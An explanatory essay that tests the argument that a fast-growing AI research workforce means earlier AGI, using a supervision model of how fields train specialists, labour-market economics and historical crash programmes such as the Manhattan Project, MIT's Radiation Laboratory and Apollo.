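# How fast a research field can add specialists, and what this implies for AI timelines

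## The argument from a growing research workforce

AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Forecasters commonly make these estimates by looking at how far the field has come in a given number of years and assuming the same pace will continue. One argument for expecting AGI sooner is based on the field's growth. When money and talent flow into a research area, it can gain equipment and specialists (people who can do original research or advanced engineering without close supervision) within a few years. If the AI field does several times as much work in the next decade as in the last, a forecast that assumes the same pace will predict AGI too late.

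Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Progress in AI depends on research effort and on computing power. Research effort means the number of researchers at work, with an adjustment for their skill and for the tools and AI systems that help them.
2. Both can expand quickly once a field looks valuable.
3. Their expansion speeds up progress.
4. So the calendar time that AI has already taken is a poor guide to the time remaining.

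Most people agree that AI needs both researchers and computers, but they disagree about how much each matters. Our World in Data's article *Scaling up* (2025) attributes the recent gains more to larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. That could mean that people matter less than computers, or only that computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI research output, suggests how computing could drive most progress even if researchers matter a great deal. It treats Moore's Law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, as the main driver of progress in AI, yet in the same model a 1% rise in labour raises research output by about 0.8%. An input's share in past progress is therefore a poor guide to what suddenly adding more of it would do.

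The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, judges exponential growth in computing power, algorithmic techniques and data technically feasible until around 2030, and describes disagreement among experts about later years. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reaches a similar conclusion about investment, hardware and energy. It also lists developments that could break the trend: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, or AI systems taking over a large part of research and development. These forecasts are mostly about technology and money. The supply of specialists grows differently because people take years to train.

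### Two published versions

Max Roser makes a simple version of this argument in his 2023 article *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*. He observes that AI grew steadily more powerful over several decades while investment and scientific effort stayed small, and that both have since grown. Corporate investment in 2021 was about 30 times its level eight years earlier, adjusted for US consumer price inflation. AI publications doubled in about a decade, and conferences became much larger. He adds that growing numbers of students should mean more researchers in the years to come. Roser reasons that a field that advanced with few resources should keep advancing quickly now that it has many more. This is one of his reasons for expecting fast progress, and he gives no date more specific than "the coming decades".

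These figures are easier to compare as annual growth rates. Thirty-fold growth in eight years is about 53% a year, since 1.53 to the eighth power is about 30. At that rate, a quantity doubles every 1.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.53). Publications took about ten years to double, which is growth of about 7% a year. The number of papers is only a rough measure of the number of researchers, but Roser's figures contain no evidence that the workforce grew as fast as the money.

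Nick Bostrom's version is more abstract. In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from the system itself, the project that builds it or the rest of the world. Bostrom expects the human contributions to rise once an approach shows promise, as researchers work harder, projects recruit more of them and buy more computing power, and rival powers rush to join in if the results are public. The increase could be especially large if success surprised the world, because a small project might then suddenly become the focus of intense worldwide effort.

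Bostrom's argument needs some adjustment before it can be used for a timeline. He is mainly describing the period after a machine reaches human level. He allows that a project may start to look promising earlier ("if not before"), and an argument about progress towards AGI depends on that brief remark. The surge he describes is also cheap only if the project starts small. A program that runs on a PC could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but a project that already runs on supercomputers cannot scale up cheaply, and Bostrom concedes that the first human-level machine may come from such a project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites spending plans of $65 billion at Meta and $500 billion at OpenAI, so AI now looks much more like the expensive case. A good part of the surge has already happened, and forecasters cannot count it again as a source of future acceleration.

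Extra effort may also not have the effect that Bostrom's argument needs. In *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes and comments from an online reading group on the book, one commenter accepts that interest would increase the effort going into AI, but points out that effort on all sorts of projects rises all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. The chapter doesn't indicate how large the increase would be. The notes also include a quick empirical check on renewable energy. Funding in the OECD countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, but the indicators of technical progress hardly responded, and some are close to straight lines. This is one example that nobody in the group investigated further, and long delays between spending and results could produce the same pattern, but Bostrom's argument still has to account for such cases. According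 to a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page, the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work may limit progress even with millions of automated researchers.

### The same facts, read the other way

A rise in the level of research effort is different from a rise in its growth rate. If a field of 1,000 researchers hires another 1,000 and then stops, its level of effort doubles once. If it instead grows by 20% a year, it passes 2,000 researchers within four years and 6,000 within ten, and keeps growing. Whether a one-time increase leads to a lasting speedup depends on recalcitrance, and Bostrom's equation can lead to a very different conclusion from the one advocates of short timelines draw.

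Bostrom illustrates the equation with a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months while people apply roughly constant effort. This requires recalcitrance to fall in proportion as capacity rises, so that each gain makes the next one easier. If effort instead doubled every 18 months along with capacity, which is probably more realistic given how steeply Roser's investment figures climb, then recalcitrance stayed constant and the added effort accounts for all of the exponential growth.

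The two histories look the same from outside until hiring and spending level off. If recalcitrance has been falling, capacity then keeps doubling every 18 months. If it has been flat, capacity rises by a constant amount each month, so the next three doublings take 26, 52 and 104 months. If it has been rising, growth slows even more sharply.

The growth that Roser reports can also be a reason to expect a slowdown. If AI needed a fast-growing workforce and fast-growing budgets to advance at its recent pace, progress will slow when they stop growing. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd expects this slowdown to begin around 2030 unless AGI arrives first. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to computing power. It combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's computing expenditure since 2018 and the company's projections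 to 2030, and estimates how much a slowdown in that spending would delay progress.

Some of the growth has to end because AI's share of the world's resources cannot exceed 100%. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* concludes for this reason that a rising share of the world's computing power cannot make up for a slowdown in Moore's Law forever. Similarly, AI can draw in a larger fraction of the world's programmers and physicists each year only until the supply of willing and able ones runs low. After that, the field can grow only as fast as the wider pool does.

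This does not mean that progress is about to slow. The inputs could keep growing for years, and AI systems could begin to supply the missing research effort themselves. But we can't tell from steady percentage growth in AI staffing alone whether progress will accelerate or continue at a constant pace that takes more researchers each year to maintain.

### Counting researcher-years instead of years

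Tom Davidson formalized the claim about calendar time in 2021 in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report treats the search for AGI as a series of trials that have all failed so far. It starts with a probability that the first trial succeeds and lowers that probability after each failure. In Davidson's central case, each trial is a calendar year, the trials begin in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth Conference on AI, and the first has a 1 in 300 chance of success. After n failures, the next trial's chance is 1/(300 + n). By the start of 2021, 65 trials had failed, so the chance of success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/380, or about 4%.

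Davidson then varies the definition of a trial. As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the method, a trial can instead be a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever put into the field, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. These changes can raise the estimate by a factor of two to four. The figures are out of date because they don't account for AI progress after 2020, but the mechanism is still useful.

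If a field's accumulated researcher-years grow by 7% a year, it passes through about seven trials every year, however large it becomes. Calendar time is therefore a good measure of trials while the growth rate is constant, but not when it changes. If the accumulated total starts to grow by 20% a year, the field passes through about 18 trials a year, and each calendar year counts for roughly two and a half of the old ones.

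On this way of counting, the conclusion about calendar time follows only if the field grows faster than it did over the period from which the forecaster takes the trend, and keeps doing so long enough to matter. This is a stronger premise than the usual one, that AI is growing. Counting in percentages also builds in diminishing returns, because each further 1% takes more people than the one before. A forecaster who thinks that a researcher-year today achieves as much as one in 1960 would count in absolute numbers and get a much shorter timeline.

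### Four ways to add research effort

A research field can grow its workforce in several ways, which differ in speed and in their limits. The most obvious is to train beginners, as in Roser's remark about rising student numbers. The drawback is the training lag, the time between when a person starts training and when they begin work as a specialist. A field that doubles its student intake this year will have few extra specialists next year.

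Conversion, which means retraining people already skilled in another field, is quicker. A physicist or statistician might move into machine learning, for example. Believers in short timelines often have conversion in mind when they imagine an AI company identifying the main obstacle to AGI and immediately hiring hundreds of mathematicians and neurobiologists to work on it. Conversion is quick because it uses training people already have, but the pool of suitable people is finite.

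Companies also hire specialists from one another. When a laboratory recruits fifty researchers from a competitor, it reports rapid growth, but the field has no more researchers than before. In Bostrom's terms, the project's optimisation power rises and the rest of the world's falls. The transfer may still speed up progress if the researchers who move get more computing power or join a more promising line of work; Bostrom notes that much of the world's research capability is not aimed at any one project's system.

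Finally, a field can raise output per person with better software, more computing power for experiments, or AI systems that take over part of the work. Roser's early example is neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs that people would otherwise have to find by hand. This adds research effort without adding researchers and largely avoids the training lag, so it could in principle be much faster than hiring.

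Only training and conversion enlarge the field, which headline numbers can easily obscure. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of them construction workers or building operators. The project also brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, but they were already physicists. Its total headcount therefore shows how fast a government can hire, not how fast a country can produce specialists.

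### Which evidence tests which premise

Most kinds of evidence bear on only part of the argument. A count of researchers can show that a field expanded quickly, but not whether the newcomers made it advance any faster. Writers often infer the second claim from the first. In the table, a crash programme is a project with very large resources and an early deadline.

| Kind of evidence | Premise it can test | What it leaves open |
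|---|---|---|
| Models of how a field trains specialists | Research effort can expand quickly (2) | Whether the newcomers speed up progress |
| Histories of crash programmes | Effort and equipment can expand quickly (2); loosely, expansion speeds progress (3) | Whether AGI resembles a project with a known engineering goal |
| Studies of funding surges | Money turns into research effort (2) and results (3) | Whether AI companies respond as public research fields did |
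| Counts of AI researchers | AI's own workforce has expanded quickly (2) | How many of the people counted are specialists |
| Records of data-centre building | Computing power can expand quickly (2) | How much of AI's progress comes from computing power |
| Measurements of what extra researchers produce | Progress depends on research effort (1); expansion speeds progress (3) | How fast the field can find more researchers |
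| Trials of AI systems doing research | Effort can expand without new people (2); such effort speeds progress (3) | Whether results on set tasks carry over to whole research programmes |
| Forecasts | The conclusion about time remaining (4) | Which premises the forecaster relied on |

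## Models of how a field trains its specialists

Most beginners in a research field learn from people who already work in it, so the number of specialists a field can train depends on how many it already has. A simple model of supervision shows how fast the field can grow.

### A supervision model

Suppose a field has S specialists. A share f of them supervise, and each supervisor has n trainees at a time, so the field has f × n × S trainees. Training takes T years on average. If trainees finish at a constant rate of 1/T, then f × n × S / T of them finish each year, and a share p of those stay in the field. Meanwhile a share d of the specialists leaves each year through retirement, death or a change of career. Subtracting departures from arrivals and dividing by S gives the annual growth rate:

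g = f × n × p / T − d

S cancels out, so with constant inputs the field grows exponentially whatever its size. Its doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g.

The two cases below use illustrative round numbers as inputs. On the doctoral route, 30% of specialists supervise four students each, a doctorate takes five years, half of the graduates stay in the field, and 3% of specialists leave each year. Growth is 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 / 5 − 0.03 = 0.09, or 9% a year, so the field doubles in about 7.7 years.

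In the conversion case, the trainees are already skilled in another field. The same share of specialists supervise, but each takes only two trainees. Training lasts one year, and 80% of trainees stay in the field. Growth is 0.3 × 2 × 0.8 / 1 − 0.03 = 0.45, or 45% a year, and the field doubles in about 1.5 years. After ten years, a field that began with 1,000 specialists would have about 2,500 on the doctoral route and 90,000 through conversion, if it could find that many people to convert.

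| Change to the inputs | Doctoral route: growth (doubling time) | Conversion: growth (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% (7.7 years) | 45% (1.5 years) |
| f, n or p a quarter higher | 12% (5.8 years) | 57% (1.2 years) |
| f, n or p a quarter lower | 6% (11.6 years) | 33% (2.1 years) |
| T a quarter shorter | 13% (5.3 years) | 61% (1.1 years) |
| d a quarter lower | 9.75% (7.1 years) | 45.75% (1.5 years) |

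Departures matter little unless the field is growing slowly. The training lag T matters most because it differs so much between the doctoral and conversion routes. Conversion adds specialists at four times the doctoral rate. Its shorter training alone would make it five times as fast, and its better retention would multiply that by 1.6, but each supervisor has half as many trainees, which halves the result.

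Retention is hard to estimate. Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, report that 38% of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers in 2013. Using 0.38 instead of 0.5 in the doctoral case cuts growth to about 6% and lengthens the doubling time to more than 11 years. The figure is only a rough guide to p, because it covers bachelor's degrees and doesn't separate people who left engineering mid-career from those who never entered it.

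A field can also raise f or n, but supervision takes time away from research. The field would make less progress now in exchange for more researchers later, which is a bad trade if AGI is only a few years away.

Assuming that trainees finish at a constant rate somewhat overstates growth in both cases, because it implies that some people complete a five-year doctorate in their first year. If everyone took exactly T years, fewer than 1/T of the trainees would finish in any given year, because a growing field always has more recent starters than people near the end. With the same inputs, growth then falls from 9% to about 7% on the doctoral route and from 45% to about 37% through conversion. The doubling times become 9.9 and 1.9 years.

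### When the pool of converts runs out

Growth at 45% a year quickly uses up the supply of recruits. In the conversion case, the field has to recruit about 1.9 people for each specialist it adds, because some recruits don't stay, some replace specialists who leave, and others are still in training. A field of 10,000 specialists that could draw on 100,000 willing and able people elsewhere would run out of them in about four years, when it had a little over 60,000 specialists. A pool twice as large would last only about 1.4 years longer.

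In practice growth would slow before then, since the keenest and best-suited people tend to move first. Once the pool is empty, the field has to rely mainly on beginners, but its larger size still lets it add more specialists each year. At 9% annual growth, a field of 60,000 adds 5,400 a year, compared with 900 for a field of 10,000.

Conversion is common in technical work. According to Kuehn and Salzman, between a fifth and a quarter of the people who say they work as engineers have degrees in other subjects, and nearly 12% have no post-secondary degree. Companies seem better able than universities to use conversion. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter from a workshop report on the market for scientists with doctorates, notes that industrial employers move people between projects in ways that blur the boundaries between fields, whereas academics rarely change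 departments. It also warns that employers who cannot find qualified people may accept less able ones. In the model, such hires count as full specialists, so headcount can grow faster than research effort.

Some countries can also recruit specialists from abroad. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues) models American firms that choose between new graduates, technical workers in other occupations and foreign recruits. It estimates that if firms had been unable to hire more foreigners in 2004 than in 1994, 7.0% to 13.6% more Americans would have worked as computer scientists in 2004, at wages 2.8% to 3.8% higher. Foreign recruits therefore partly took the place of Americans who would otherwise have trained in the field or moved into it from other occupations. Recruiting a specialist from abroad, like hiring one from a competitor, does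 not change the worldwide total.

### Why a shortage can last for years

The supervision model leaves out wages. It assumes that every training place will be filled and that employers can pay everyone who stays. In the 1950s, when American policymakers worried about a shortage of scientists and engineers, economists studied how pay and hiring adjust. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense such a shortage could exist. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, used the term "dynamic shortage" for a shortage that persists while wages are rising.

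In the textbook account, a shortage pushes up wages, higher wages attract workers and put off some employers, and the shortage disappears. But employers raise pay gradually. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the wage that would fill every post keeps moving up as actual wages approach it. Kenneth Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked occupations. For a single occupation it reduces to two equations:

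rate of change of the wage = k × X

rate of change of X = e − m × k × X

Here X is the number of unfilled posts, k is how strongly wages react to unfilled posts, e is the number of posts that rising demand adds each year, and m is the number of unfilled posts that a wage rise of one percentage point removes. If X starts at zero, it rises and then levels off at e / (m × k).

For example, suppose demand adds 1,000 posts a year, each percentage point increase in wages removes 200 vacancies, and employers raise wages by one point a year for every 500 posts they can't fill. The shortage settles at 2,500 posts, and wages rise by five points a year. If employers reacted twice as quickly, the shortage would settle at 1,250 posts, but wages would still rise by five points a year.

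The workforce grows throughout because rising pay keeps drawing people in. Companies can therefore complain that they can't find enough AI researchers even while the number of researchers is growing rapidly. Such complaints show that demand is rising faster than pay is adjusting.

In Arrow's version with many occupations, engineers can do the work of mathematicians or physicists, and employers can replace expensive mathematicians with more computing, which creates demand for electrical engineers. When demand rises in one occupation, wages usually rise in the others too, even where demand has not changed. An AI company that recruits physicists makes physicists more expensive for every employer, itself included, so converts from other fields cost more to hire as their numbers grow.

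### Cobwebs and forward-looking students

In Arrow's equations, supply responds to wages immediately, but real students need years to qualify. Richard Freeman built a model around that delay in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains this model using a sudden rise in demand, such as the one that followed the creation of NASA in 1958.

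Suppose 100,000 engineers earn $100,000 each when demand jumps. Almost nobody new can qualify for four years, so employers bid against one another and the wage rises to $130,000. More students choose engineering because of the higher wage. Four years later there are 124,000 engineers, and employers will hire them all only at $106,000. At that wage, fewer students choose engineering and some engineers leave, so eight years after the jump the number is down to about 105,000 and the wage is back up to $125,000. The swings gradually shrink, and the market settles at about 113,000 engineers earning $117,000. The path looks like a cobweb on a graph of wages against the number of engineers.

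Students in this model make the mistake of choosing a career based on current wages, although they will graduate into a market that thousands of others have entered for the same reason. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth of the first four years would make a similar mistake. Peter Syverson tested the model in a thesis by replicating Freeman's results for 1948 to 1972 and extending them to 1986. He reports that the model followed engineering enrolments accurately, and that research and development spending and engineers' starting pay relative to that of other graduates were important influences.

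Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, replied that students are less short-sighted than this. The National Academies chapter sets out an earlier version of their model, which has four equations:

- The wage depends on the number of engineers and on anything that shifts demand for them.
- The number of new entrants depends on the lifetime earnings they expect, on the appeal of other professions and on the previous year's entry.
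- The stock of engineers equals last year's stock, minus those who left, plus those who joined.
- Expected career prospects depend on future earnings, with earnings further in the future counting for less.

Their equation for the stock of engineers uses the same accounting as the supervision model, except that students' choices, rather than the number of supervisors, determine how many people enter. A real field needs both willing students and people to teach them, so it can grow only as fast as the scarcer of the two allows.

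Ryoo and Rosen compared several assumptions about how students form their expectations, including the cobweb assumption that they look only at current wages. They concluded that students look ahead. For instance, when many students are already studying engineering, fewer new ones enrol because they expect more competition when they graduate. Enrolment still responds strongly to career prospects, but it swings less than the cobweb assumption predicts. Ryoo and Rosen inferred that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than students and employers do.

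This reply is more convincing for engineers with a bachelor's degree than for researchers. Participants in the National Academies workshop pointed out that the lag is much longer for doctorates, that turning points in demand show up in the data only years after they happen, and that students may overestimate their chances of a breakthrough. Much of the demand for doctoral students also comes from research grants, which pay for their labour whether or not anyone will employ them afterwards. Earlier empirical studies of graduate enrolment in science and engineering have tended to find cobweb behaviour.

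Foresight does not completely remove the swings, either. *Enrollment Responses To Labour Market Conditions* (Shimotsu and Majumdar, 2006) studied Canadian scientists and engineers and simulated a one-time improvement in research funding. Even when students formed rational expectations, the number of science graduates rose at first, then stayed below its long-run level for a long time while the field absorbed the initial increase.

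Skilled temporary visas and postdoctoral researchers can both shorten the delay. The National Academy of Engineering observes that since the United States expanded these visas in 1990, employers have been able to change the number of engineers within about a year, which makes the cycles faster and the wage changes smaller. Employers can also hire postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary research posts after their doctorates, at short notice until the supply runs out. The National Academies chapter reports that more than 80% of new doctorates in the biological sciences went on to such posts. However, these posts also keep many people out of permanent jobs for longer.

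Students' expectations also make AI an unusual case. Under Ryoo and Rosen's model, a student who expects AI systems to take over much of research within five years has less reason to start a doctorate today, even if AI researchers are very well paid.

### The burden of knowledge

So far T has been constant. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) gives a reason for it to rise. As a field accumulates results, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Its members can study for longer, or learn a narrower area and work in teams.

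Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. He used an inventor's age at their first patent as a measure of when their education ended, and found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes to public records. Among inventors who first appeared in the data between ages 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch technical fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. The inventors with known ages were not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also held within that group.

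If all of the 0.66 years were added to doctoral training, T in the supervision model would rise from 5 to 5.66 over a decade, and growth would fall from 9% to 7.6%. This slowdown is noticeable, but it matters far less than the choice between doctoral training and conversion.

Jones also compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Fields with deeper knowledge had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but those inventors were not older at their first patent. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and amusement device patents had 1.41, though people in both fields started inventing at about the same age.

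In Jones's model, if one field demanded much more study than another for the same lifetime income, people would avoid it until its rewards rose. In equilibrium, innovators of the same generation therefore get the same amount of education whichever field they choose, but study more narrowly in deeper fields. The amount of education a person needs depends on the breadth of what they learn multiplied by its depth, so in a field twice as deep, each person masters half the breadth. A team must cover the whole area, so someone who knows half of it needs one partner, and someone who knows a quarter needs three.

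In a growing field, the burden of knowledge may therefore show up less in how long training takes than in what each specialist can do alone. If every inventor belonged to a single team, 1,000 inventors would have formed about 578 teams at the 1975 average and 429 at the later one, a drop that a count of specialists would not show.

AI papers show similar trends. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose between 1983 and 2023 in a sample from the Semantic Scholar database, which covered 5,186 technical papers in 12 long-running AI journals and conferences. Both rose more steeply in 1,422 prominent AI preprints, most of them from the last decade of that period.

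Team size and the length of reference lists are weak proxies for the burden of knowledge. Teams may have grown because universities expect graduate students to publish more, which they can do by joining one another's papers, or because large experiments need more engineers. Reference lists may have grown because academic norms changed or because there is more to cite. The sample also has gaps, with only 48 papers from before 2000 for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It mixes newcomers with established researchers and does not record anyone's age. The data are consistent with a rising burden in AI but provide no estimate of how much longer AI researchers now need to train.

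Knowledge does not always accumulate in this way. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Copernicus. Astronomers before him spent years learning the elaborate loops that an Earth-centred system needed, and his Sun-centred model made most of that learning unnecessary. Tools also reduce what people must learn. A programmer can use a laptop without knowing how to make a processor. The essay attributes older authors and larger teams mainly to the decline of academic institutions, including cautious funders and closed networks of reviewers. That explanation fits universities better than it fits Jones's patent data, in which team sizes also rose in company and government research. Jones allows that a scientific revolution could simplify a field and reduce the burden. AI may have had such a change already, since a beginner who trains neural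 networks today can skip learning about most of the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s.

### How a field becomes able to train its own successors

The supervision model starts from existing supervisors, and new fields have few. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied how fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, which they define as being able to attract money and expertise without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. They examined ten fields, including AI, fusion power and RNA vaccines, and recorded year by year whether each of 29 factors was present.

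Snodin and Kinniment judge that quantum computing was not self-sustaining in 1993, when it consisted of a little theoretical work paid for out of general funds for basic science. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers efficiently, which threatened widely used forms of encryption. By 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and inviting research proposals, and experimenters had built a first quantum logic gate. Snodin and Kinniment count the field as self-sustaining from then on.

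Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, a median of 18 years after the first deliberate work on the technology. The time ranged from 5 years for genetic circuits to 63 for cultured meat. In the 20 years before becoming self-sustaining, most of the eight gained early prototypes, practical designs, a network of researchers in regular contact, and funders who accepted a high risk of failure. Most did not have a prestigious advocate or international competition at that point.

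Funding alone was not enough. All eight fields that became self-sustaining first had funding that tolerated failure, but some took more than ten years after getting it. The other two, atomically precise manufacturing and a programme of research into reversing ageing, had such funding for a decade or more but did not become self-sustaining. Both lacked prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists.

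Snodin cautions that these results may not generalise far. He and Kinniment chose fields they knew or could easily research, and spent only 10 to 20 hours on most of them. The same person judged both the factors and the year a field became self-sustaining, which could make the two look more closely related than they are. Some factors, such as having at least five researchers in contact, are also almost part of the definition of a self-sustaining field.

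AI as a whole passed this stage decades ago, so the 18-year median is weak evidence of how fast it can grow now. The median matters more if AGI depends on an approach that only a handful of people understand. At 9% a year, such an approach would take about 43 years to grow from 20 specialists to 1,000. At the conversion rate of 45%, it would take less than nine years, and AI already has many researchers in neighbouring areas who could switch. Whether they would switch early probably depends on the kind of evidence that preceded growth in the fields Snodin and Kinniment studied, such as a working prototype or a striking result.

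## Crash programmes and rapid expansions of the past

In the supervision model, a field doubles in size every 1.5 to 1.9 years while it can convert people from other fields, and every 8 to 10 years when it relies on new PhDs. Past expansions are a rough check on these figures. The crash programmes that met their deadlines grew at about the conversion rate or faster, mainly because they hired people who were already scientists or engineers. American physics after 1945 is the best-known attempt to train large numbers of specialists instead.

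### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. In 1942 the bomb was still only a plan, but 22 months later, in June 1944, the project employed 125,310 people. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) took the employment figures in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* from a once-secret personnel report.

Growth from zero has no doubling time, but the Manhattan Project's spending gives some idea of how fast it expanded. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's article reproduces monthly totals from an official history. They rise from $2.0 million in January 1943 to $111.4 million in August 1944, doubling every 3.3 months on average.

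Far more people worked on the project than it employed at its peak. Its contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that nearly half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. At Hanford, in Washington State, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, the monthly rate was 17% for construction workers and 6.6% for plant operators. In the supervision model, the assumed departure rate for specialists was 3% a year. A project can survive losing a fifth of its construction workers every month if replacements can start within days, but it can't replace nuclear physicists that quickly.

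Most of the effort went into factories at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, also by Wellerstein, these two sites took about 80% of the money. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%. Wellerstein's graph of contractor staff shows it employing a couple of thousand people at most, or less than 2% of the project's peak. Scientists also worked at other sites, so they made up a somewhat larger share of the whole project.

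Growth at Los Alamos is hard to measure because secrecy prevented a census until 1946. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) puts the population at about 1,500 in January 1943, 5,675 at the end of 1944 and 8,200 in 1945. The first figure consists almost entirely of construction workers, and the later ones include cooks, guards and families. The record is clearer for the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army set up in October 1943 to keep drafted scientists at the laboratory and to fill technical posts. Two years later it had 1,823 men, most of them engineers or people with similar training who came directly from the Army's college programme. Los Alamos therefore used some recently trained people, but the Army could order them there, and experienced scientists directed their work.

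Those scientists were already experts when they arrived. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, spent the first three months of 1943 recruiting across the country. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists nine universities, the project's laboratory in Chicago and the National Bureau of Standards as sources of recruits. The earliest staff had worked on related problems with Oppenheimer at the University of California. Recruiting was extremely difficult, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, because most candidates were already doing important work elsewhere.

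The recruits also had a theory to start from, since physicists understood in outline how a nuclear weapon would work before the laboratory opened. The first test explosion took place only 28 months after the first scientists arrived, according to Atomic Archive. The crash programme took up less than half of the six and a half years between the discovery of fission, in December 1938, and the test. Before the programme began, a small government committee spent several fairly unproductive years on exploratory work, until British calculations persuaded the United States to expand the work.

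Some hard research remained. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium made in reactors released too many stray neutrons for the gun-type bomb they had planned. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, and an implosion bomb worked within a year. This is good evidence that a large group of experts can change direction quickly. However, the Los Alamos physicists knew exactly what the bomb had to do and could estimate how much material it needed. They were much less able to predict the project's cost, which was about $2 billion, five times the estimate President Roosevelt had approved.

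### The Radiation Laboratory

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed microwave radar, was smaller than the Manhattan Project but is a better example of how fast researchers can move into a new field. The American Institute of Physics reports that it grew from 30 physicists in 1940 to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, a 130-fold increase in five years with a doubling time of 0.7 years.

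That figure overstates the growth in specialists because it compares an initial group of physicists with a final total that includes technicians, machinists and office staff. If a third of the final staff were researchers, for example, the number of researchers would have doubled every 0.9 years, still faster than the 1.5 to 1.9 years in the conversion example.

The laboratory grew by turning scientists from other fields into radar specialists. Research Corporation (2012) describes a staff of civilian and academic scientists from many disciplines. Many of the leading physicists had worked on atomic nuclei and had never built radar, but they knew electronics and high-frequency equipment from their own experiments and learned quickly. The laboratory opened in autumn 1940, and by January 1941 a radar set on an MIT roof was picking up echoes from buildings across the river.

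Like Los Alamos, the laboratory started from a device or principle that others had already shown to work. Britain had a working chain of radar stations before the war. In September 1940 British scientists brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a compact device that produced powerful microwaves. The laboratory's task was to turn the magnetron into equipment for aircraft, ships and guns. According to MIT News, the laboratory designed almost half of the radar used in the war and more than 100 different systems.

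The laboratory closed on 31 December 1945, and most of its staff went back to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. For five years, conversion had moved researchers between fields without adding many to the national total. It also took teachers and students away from universities, and the number of new physics doctorates fell during the war. In the supervision model, the wartime projects raised current research effort partly by lowering f, the share of specialists who supervise.

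### Apollo

NASA kept the best records of any of these programmes. Its employees and contract workers together numbered 46,700 in June 1960 and 411,000 in June 1965, doubling every 1.6 years (NASA, 2023). The number of scientists and engineers rose from 10,800 in 1960 to a peak of 91,700 in 1966, doubling every 1.9 years. These figures cover all of NASA's work, about two-thirds of which was crewed spaceflight in the mid-1960s.

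Annual growth varied widely around the average. The number of scientists and engineers rose by 70% in the year to June 1961, by 80% the next year and by 78% the year after. Growth then fell to 37%, and to about 6% in each of the next two years. By June 1968, 13 months before the first Moon landing, the number of scientists and engineers was 29% below its peak, and total employment was 40% below its peak. Apollo needed its largest workforce several years before the landing, while contractors were designing and building the equipment.

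NASA's own staff also grew partly through transfers. The agency began in October 1958 with about 8,000 people from its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. In July 1960, 4,256 more moved from the Army's rocket centre in Alabama. This transfer accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 57% growth in NASA's workforce in the second half of that year. The Army's engineers brought the Saturn rocket project with them, a year before President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing.

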